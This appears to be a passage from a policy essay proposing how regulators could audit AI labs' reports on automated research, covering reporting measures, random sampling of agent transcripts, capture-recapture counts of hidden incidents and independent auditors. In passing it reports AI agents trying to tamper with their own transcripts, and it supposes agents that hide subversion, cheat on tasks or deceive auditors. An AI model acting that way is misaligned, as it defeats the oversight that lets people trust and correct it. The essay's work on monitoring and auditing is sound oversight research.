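
OpenAI and Anthropic provide one example of each direction. OpenAI cited its agents' running time to promote better models, while the public version of Anthropic's August report left out how close its estimate was to a doubling. Neither example proves that the company meant to mislead.

A threshold makes it especially tempting for a lab to choose the method that gives the answer it wants. Suppose a lab's policy requires expensive precautions once AI has doubled the lab's pace of research, and reasonable methods put the speedup anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 times. The lab can report 1.9 to its safety board and 2.3 to investors without altering any data. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a real lab may have an even wider range to choose from.

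A figure deserves more trust when it goes against what the lab wanted at the time. OpenAI sells coding agents, so its admission that they succeeded on only 25% of one kind of coding task is more convincing than its 79% figure for monitoring training runs. The extra deaths in muraglitazar's trials were persuasive for the same reason, since the drug's maker did not want to find them. This test fails when a lab is raising money and lobbying against regulation in the same month, because a high figure could help with the first and a low figure with the second.

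### Drug regulation as a model for AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, had already made a detailed case for borrowing from the agency. It argued that the most capable general-purpose models are newer than the FDA's highest-risk devices and at least as complex, and that developers should therefore have to demonstrate safety before release. The institute also valued the FDA's access to evidence, which can include patient data and internal emails.

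Supporters of approval can point to thalidomide, which the FDA refused to approve and which caused deformities in about 20,000 children worldwide. Critics point to delays in approving beta blockers. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA did not approve one of them, propranolol, for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, ten years after first approving it, and cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for deaths caused by delaying a useful one. The essay adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models last only 10 to 15 months.

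The critics also expect approval to favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that this is a risk. These objections to approval before release are serious, but they are much weaker against reporting, because a lab can keep using a model while it files a report. However, the FDA gets much of its evidence because it can refuse approval, so a reporting duty for AI labs without that power behind it may work less well than the one in medicine.

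Carpenter and Ezell think approval may not yet be workable for AI. A drug is an identifiable molecule, its maker tests it mostly for harms that experts know to look for, and doctors and insurers help the FDA keep unapproved drugs off the market. Other people can modify an AI model after its developer has tested it, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone assign probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell stress that this may change. The American drug law of 1906 did not let the government refuse a drug before sale, and the government gained that power only in the 1930s. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports seriously considering approval for frontier AI but says that significant work must come first.

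For automated research, the harder problem is deciding when to require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that approval works for medical products because their risks begin when they reach consumers, but experts don't agree on when AI's risks begin. If the danger begins when a lab uses a model to build its successor, approval at release comes too late. Lorica finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require an evaluation before that internal use than to ban self-improvement, but asks who would set the criteria. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, so independent judges may be scarce.

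Banking may be a closer parallel. The AI Now Institute (2024) suggested that FDA methods suit particular uses of AI, while financial regulation might suit the underlying models. Carpenter and Ezell write that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each American bank every quarter, and that government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. By comparison, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic. Even in banking, stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

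### Whether auditing comes too early

Cotra argued in September 2026 that people calling for audits of AI labs were "putting the cart before the horse", because researchers lack settled methods and labs' claims are too vague to check. She added that no lab's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants labs and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can.

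Cotra gives several reasons for publishing. Rival labs find it hard to share details privately, so their researchers learn mostly from one another's public papers and reports. Scientists outside the labs would suffer in a catastrophe but gain less from fast progress than lab staff do, so they might weigh risk against speed differently. Publication would also let readers judge the evaluators, including her own employer, METR, and make it harder for a lab to choose a friendly evaluator.

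Brundage and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They see rigorous audits based on non-public information as a practical way to justify trust in a lab's safety claims. They define four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

Cotra's objection is strongest for judgments about catastrophic risk and weaker for many figures on automation. An auditor with the logs and the full list of tasks could already recalculate OpenAI's 46% success rate. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, similarly separates generating facts from analysing evidence and suggests the two may need different skills.

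Drug regulation also began before its methods were settled. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's standards for reviewing drugs developed alongside new pharmacological and experimental methods. But some early audits of AI labs will end in disagreement, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, even among the people who carried it out.

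## A reporting scheme for automated AI research

A scheme for checking AI labs' reports on their automated research could take most of its parts from drug and device safety reporting, including fixed definitions, deadlines, a named responsible officer and records that inspectors may open. It would have to go further than medicine usually does by having a regulator choose and pay the auditors, and an arbitrator limit what a lab could remove from the auditors' published reports. Every part has drawbacks. A determined lab could also get around any one part, so they work only in combination.

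### Which measures to report, and to whom

Chan, Padarath and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, rated each of their 14 measures for how hard it would be to collect and how much it might reveal. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly combining labs' figures into industry totals. Their ratings suggest the following division for ten of the measures:

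| Measure | What the lab would report | Sensitivity | Best audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skill | AI's scores, beside people's where available | Low | Public |
| Staff survey | Time saved, by type of task | Low | Public |
| Researchers' time | Shares spent coding, directing agents and reviewing their work | Low to moderate | Public, in broad categories |
| Efficiency gains | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Low to moderate | Public |
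| Computing's share of research spending | One percentage | Moderate | Regulator, with an industry average for the public |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Number, severity, likely cause and how staff found out | Moderate to high | Regulator, with an industry total for the public |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of sampled outputs with defects, by level of human review | Moderate to high | Regulator |
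| Agents' permissions | What agents may do without approval | Moderate to high | Regulator, with a short public summary |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to, for example, launching a training run | High | Regulator |
| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | High | Regulator, with an industry total for the public |

Several of these figures are hard to interpret alone. If computing rises from 70% to 80% of a lab's research spending, agents may be replacing researchers, or the lab may have started a larger training run or paid more for chips. A regulator that also knew how the lab divided its computing power could tell whether the extra money went to agents.

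An industry total protects a lab's secrets only if enough labs contribute. With two labs, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A total can also hide the worst performer. If five labs have two subversion incidents each and a sixth has 50, the public sees 60 incidents, an average of ten per lab. The regulator should therefore say publicly when one lab accounts for most of a total, even if it does not name the lab.

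Large labs can already collect much of this. OpenAI's November report has sections on agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time and what they think of AI.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, ask for more description and fewer trends. Their questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. For example, they ask whether agents usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. If a lab will answer only a few questions, they would give priority to these:

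- What worrying behaviour does the lab monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

A lab could answer most of these in generalities, but an auditor could check the proportion of changes that were reviewed against the lab's records. The two proposals complement each other, since a regulator needs numbers to see a trend and descriptions to understand its cause.

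Charnock and colleagues' definition also helpfully covers any model that does important internal work, such as research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. If the definition excluded public models, a lab could leave its agents out of the report by running them on one. Charnock and colleagues support publishing summaries of how labs allocate computing power, but warn that a visible shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up. That risk is a reason to publish only industry totals.

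### Definitions and plans fixed in advance

Without the protocol that the company wrote before the Paxil trial, outsiders could not have shown that the article changed the trial's outcome measures. An AI lab should likewise file its definitions and analysis plan with the regulator before each quarter begins. A plan for reporting agents' success rate would have to specify what counts as human help, who or what grades the work, and how to treat tasks that staff stopped, tasks with unclear outcomes and attempts in which the agent cheated. It would also have to name one main analysis, so that the lab could not run ten and publish only the most favorable one.

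Common definitions would let readers compare labs. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says that standard, regular disclosures are more useful for accountability than disclosures whose form the company decides. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

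A drawback of this scheme is that it is rigid. Measures of AI research go out of date quickly, and a lab might spend two years reporting on a task that no longer matters. A lab should be able to change a definition if it reports results under both the old and new versions for two quarters. Suppose a lab used to count a task as aided if a person sent the agent any message, and now counts it as aided only if the person corrects a mistake. If agents succeed unaided on 40% of tasks under the old definition and 52% under the new one, readers can see that the new definition alone added 12 percentage points.

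A lab might also file a plan so vague that it permits almost any analysis. The regulator could test for this by giving two analysts the same plan and practice data, and rejecting the plan if they reach different figures.

### A responsible officer and a clock

Each lab would name a senior officer who signs its reports and keeps a list of its models, agent systems, contractors and sources of records. European drug law requires something similar, but Roche's officer could not oversee reports that never reached the safety department. A lab's officer would therefore need the right to read any log and to take concerns directly to the board. Auditors would need the list because they cannot ask for records they don't know exist. Medtronic blamed its lost Infuse study partly on the lack of a master list.

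The list would also prevent what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a lab's best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal model. Auditors could instead choose systems from the list at random.

A frontier lab can easily afford an officer's salary. The bigger risk is that executives will appoint someone too junior to argue with them, then blame that person when a report turns out to be false. The chief executive should therefore sign the reports too.

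Labs would file routine reports every quarter and report serious incidents within 15 days. Charnock and colleagues would also require a new report whenever a lab's internal use of AI changes significantly, but they acknowledge that such changes may be frequent enough to make labs rush. A one-page notice of each new model or new kind of work, followed by the figures at the end of the quarter, would reduce that burden.

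The deadline for reporting an incident should be counted from the day an employee or an automated monitor first flags it. If it were counted from the day a person confirms the incident, a lab could meet every deadline by leaving alerts unread. Monitors may produce thousands of false alarms, so the lab would report only the confirmed incidents.

Missing dates hamper studies of late device reports, so each report from an AI lab would give the dates of the incident, the alert and the submission, and the regulator's system would reject any form that lacks one. Short deadlines produce incomplete reports, so labs should be able to add corrections, as long as the regulator keeps the original.

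### Records that inspectors can open

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to a lab's models and systems, but they think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because the labs' published safety frameworks leave a written record. This seems too optimistic, because a written record discourages false claims only if somebody can compare it with the facts. GSK's written account of Study 329 stood for years before outsiders read the patients' forms.

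Labs would therefore keep every transcript of their agents' work, the complete list of tasks, the grader's verdicts and the monitors' alerts for at least two years. Agents must not be able to edit these records, because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face break-in.

Researchers can use transcripts to investigate questions that a lab never thought to ask. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of colleagues working with a coding agent to investigate whether transcripts could help estimate how much AI raises productivity. An auditor could try the same with a lab's transcripts and compare the result with the lab's staff survey.

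Storage is cheap compared with training, but the stored records would attract thieves because they describe a lab's best methods, and they would contain employees' private messages. Auditors should therefore read them at the lab and copy only what they need. A lab could obstruct auditors by supplying records in an awkward form, as GSK did when it showed the Paxil forms one page at a time, so the regulator would require a searchable format.

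A more serious evasion would be to run some agents outside the logged systems. An auditor can look for this by comparing the computing power used with the work declared. If a lab's accounts show that agents used 1 million chip-hours in a quarter, but the tasks on its list explain only 800,000, the auditor can ask what the other 200,000 were used for. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that this accounting is technically hard, and that in less intensive audits the auditor will probably have to take a lab's claims about computing on trust.

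### What a random sample can show

Nobody can read every transcript, but a random sample can test a published figure. Suppose a lab reports that its agents completed 46% of their research tasks without help, according to an AI grader. An auditor draws 200 tasks at random from the complete list and asks people to grade them without seeing the AI's verdicts. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is:

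1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points

If the people pass 92 of the 200 tasks, or 46%, the true rate is probably between 39% and 53%, and the lab's figure is consistent with the sample. If they pass only 70, the range is about 28% to 42%, and the lab has probably overstated its agents' success.

Comparing the two verdicts on each task gives a more precise result. Suppose the AI grader passed 92 of these 200 tasks, and people rejected 26 of those but passed four that the AI had failed. The AI grader's pass count was then 22 tasks too high, or 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin is smaller because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would affect both pass rates.

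These calculations assume that the list is complete, that every task had the same chance of selection and that the graders were correct. The margin of error covers only random variation in which tasks were selected. If the lab left its failures off the list, a larger sample would not correct the estimate. Graders also make mistakes, so two of them should grade some of the same tasks to show how often they disagree.

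If grading takes half an hour per task, 200 tasks require 100 hours of skilled work. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many tasks. To prevent the lab from editing the chosen transcripts, the auditor should draw the sample after the lab has locked the quarter's records, and copy the transcripts before telling anyone which were chosen.

A smaller sample can show whether the records are reliable. Suppose 5% of a lab's transcripts are defective, for instance because the agent logged a command it never ran. The chance that 60 randomly chosen transcripts are all sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so an auditor who reads 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one defect.

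This assumes that the lab has far more than 60 transcripts, that the draw is random and that the auditor recognises every defect. An auditor who recognises only half the defects has a 78% chance of finding one. If only 1% of the transcripts are defective, even a perfect auditor has a 45% chance of finding a defect in 60 transcripts, and would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

A clean sample of 60 is thus good evidence against widespread defects but poor evidence against rare ones. Since one act of sabotage in a training run could matter more than a hundred sloppy logs, auditors should also choose some records by risk, as drug inspectors do. They must keep these records out of the sample, because including them would make the estimated defect rate too high.

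### Incidents on neither list

An auditor who samples recorded tasks learns little about incidents that nobody recorded. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a lab's count of subversion incidents could fall far below the true number, because AI systems may try to avoid detection. With two separate lists of incidents, an auditor can roughly estimate how many are missing, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals.

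Suppose staff report 40 incidents in a year, a search of the logs finds 50, and 20 incidents appear on both lists:

| | Found in the logs | Not found in the logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by staff | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not reported by staff | 30 | 30 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 50 | 50 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The log search found 50 incidents, including 20 of the 40 that staff reported, or half. If it also found half of all incidents, the total is 100 (40 × 50 / 20). The two lists contain 70 different incidents, so about 30 are on neither.

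For this to work, both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Every entry must be a real incident, and the auditor must be able to tell when two entries describe the same one. The lists must also be independent, meaning that the log search is no more likely to find an incident that staff reported than one they did not. Even if all this holds, the true total could be anywhere from about 75 to 120 because of chance.

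Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because some incidents may be hard for anyone to see. If agents hid another 50 incidents from both staff and the log search, the two lists would not change. The estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150, with 80 incidents on neither list.

The lists can also influence each other. Suppose the lab sends its log alerts to staff, who then report 20 of the 30 incidents that only the logs had caught. Staff reports rise to 60 and the overlap rises to 40, so the estimate falls to 75, although the number of incidents has not changed. A lab could do this on purpose to get a reassuring estimate. If staff instead leave out ten incidents because they know the logs have caught them, their list falls to 30, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 150.

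The auditor should therefore collect staff reports before anyone sees the results of the log search, and the regulator should use the estimate to decide where to investigate, not publish it as a count. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose telling an AI system to sabotage work in a controlled copy of the lab's environment and counting how often the monitoring catches it. If the monitoring catches only 10 of 40 planted attempts, the assumption that it catches half of real ones looks too high. The auditor knows how many attempts were planted, although they may differ from real ones.

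### Auditors the lab does not choose

All of this depends on auditors willing to report bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions each year. Factories often paid less than a proper audit cost, which suggested that some auditors took no measurements.

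The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced check by an independent agency. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. The difference persisted when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors working under both systems, so it did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

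The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also involved a quantity that a second team could remeasure within weeks, whereas an auditor's opinion on how much AI has accelerated research is harder to check. But the result should apply fairly well to countable things, such as whether an agent finished a task or a report arrived on time.

The safest course is to copy the whole package. A levy on large labs would fund a central pool, the regulator would assign qualified auditors at random, and a second auditor would repeat about a fifth of the work without warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent research on alternatives to payment by the audited company, though it does not endorse a particular way of paying auditors. It also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

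The same paper gives rough costs for its four levels of audit:

| Level | Length and likely cost | Main evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements and limited tests | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Evidence the auditors gather, including samples of logs | Problems outside the samples and long-running concealment |
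| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The random samples described above belong at level 2. The paper reserves payment from a source other than the lab and the authority to examine any area of concern for level 3, but a legislature could adopt both now because they depend on law rather than new technology.

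Even the smallest company that California counts as a large developer could afford a $1 million audit, but auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time in organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety. Random assignment could send a lab someone who doesn't understand its work, so the regulator might assign only the lead auditor at random and let that person hire specialists. Recent lab employees could fill narrow technical roles without leading an audit.

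A lab could still influence its auditors by offering them jobs. Requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they have audited would reduce this influence, but in such a small field it would also discourage some good people from becoming auditors.

### Staff who talk to auditors

Employees may know which records are missing from the list an auditor receives. The scheme would protect any employee or contractor who gives relevant information to the regulator or an assigned auditor, even if company policy forbids the disclosure. This protection is broader than California's, which might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

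Auditors should also interview some employees at random. If only volunteers spoke to them, managers could easily guess who had complained.

Some employees will disclose more than they need to, or make false accusations out of resentment. Limiting the protection to people who are themselves bound to secrecy reduces the damage, and auditors can check accusations against the logs. A lab could comply with the rule and still keep most of its staff from learning about incidents, so auditors should ask who has access to the incident log and why others don't.

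*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that its highest level of audit include rewards for staff who reveal theft or hidden computing. Rewards might produce information that protection alone would not, but an employee might also delay reporting a small problem until it grew enough to earn a larger reward.

### Penalties that begin early

The FDA's unused fines for missing trial results suggest that penalties for AI labs should start small and take effect without a decision by an official who might prefer to avoid a fight:

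1. When a report is late, the regulator's website names the lab the next day.
2. After 30 days, the lab pays a weekly fine tied to its revenue. At 0.1% of annual revenue, a company with revenue of $10 billion would pay $10 million a week.
3. If the lab conceals records or repeatedly breaks the rules, it must pay for a more intensive audit and may not give its agents new permissions until the auditors finish.

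Heavy penalties can make staff cautious with inspectors, as the Roche case showed, and discourage a lab from looking for its own mistakes. The regulator should therefore reduce the fine only if a lab finds the problem itself and reports it before an auditor asks for the relevant records. A lab might exploit this by reporting trivial faults and hiding serious ones, so self-reporting should not shorten the next audit.

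A lab may also prefer paying a fine to opening its files. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, which accounting standards already provide for. Since figures on automation can be too high or too low, the auditor can instead publish the full range, counting all the withheld results first as failures and then as successes.

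Governments could offer rewards as well. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that labs might exchange transparency about their internal systems for access to energy and government help with security. The offer might persuade labs that would otherwise fight the scheme in court. But a government that has promised electricity to a lab may be reluctant to announce that the lab's reports are false, so a separate body should judge whether the reports are accurate.

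### Trade secrets and what the public must take on trust

Anthropic's redactions left readers of METR's November assessment with a conclusion and little of the best evidence for it. A better procedure would give auditors access to secrets and protect their right to publish what they concluded:

1. The auditors read sensitive records at the lab, on its equipment. Only a few of them see training methods, under a strict duty of confidentiality.
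2. The lab may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditors keep its objections on file.
3. The regulator and the lab's board receive the full report.
4. The lab marks each passage it wants to withhold from the public and explains why.
5. The auditors replace the passage with the most informative statement that keeps the secret, such as a range in place of an exact figure.
6. If the lab and the auditors disagree, an independent arbitrator decides within 30 days.
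7. The lead auditor signs a public statement that the published version is a fair summary, or explains why they cannot.

Much of this follows *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends secure access, full reports for boards, signed summaries and arbitration over redactions. The scheme would add a list of things labs could not redact: the auditors' overall conclusion and their confidence in it, the measures the law makes public, whether the lab has crossed one of its own thresholds, and whether the public version leaves out important evidence.

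Suppose a lab's rate of progress has doubled, and the auditors find that a secret training method explains 30% to 50% of the acceleration and AI assistance most of the rest. A rival would learn a lot from a description of the method but little from the percentages, so the public report would give the percentages, and readers could judge how much of the acceleration came from automation. This procedure would probably have changed Anthropic's August statement on acceleration, because an auditor who had read the private version could have refused to sign until the public version gave the company's central estimate.

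A lab might try to hide an embarrassing fact by putting it in the same paragraph as a real secret. Auditors could prevent most of this by rewriting the paragraph. Redactions should also expire after, say, 18 months unless the lab persuades the arbitrator to renew them, since most research secrets lose their value quickly. Security weaknesses would stay secret until the lab had fixed them. Arbitrators will sometimes make mistakes, and a secret is more likely to leak when more people see it. Labs would bear the harm, and the risk of leaks is the strongest reason to keep audit teams small.

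The public would still have to trust that the lab's list of tasks was complete, that the auditors had understood what they read and that the arbitrator had been right to withhold a passage, because readers could not check any of this. They would also depend on the regulator to act on confidential reports.

Having a second auditor repeat a fifth of each audit would reduce the need for trust, because that auditor could publish whether the results matched without revealing the evidence. But agreement is reassuring only if the two auditors could have made different mistakes. Both would be reading transcripts that the agents had helped to write, so an agent that deceived one auditor might well deceive the other.
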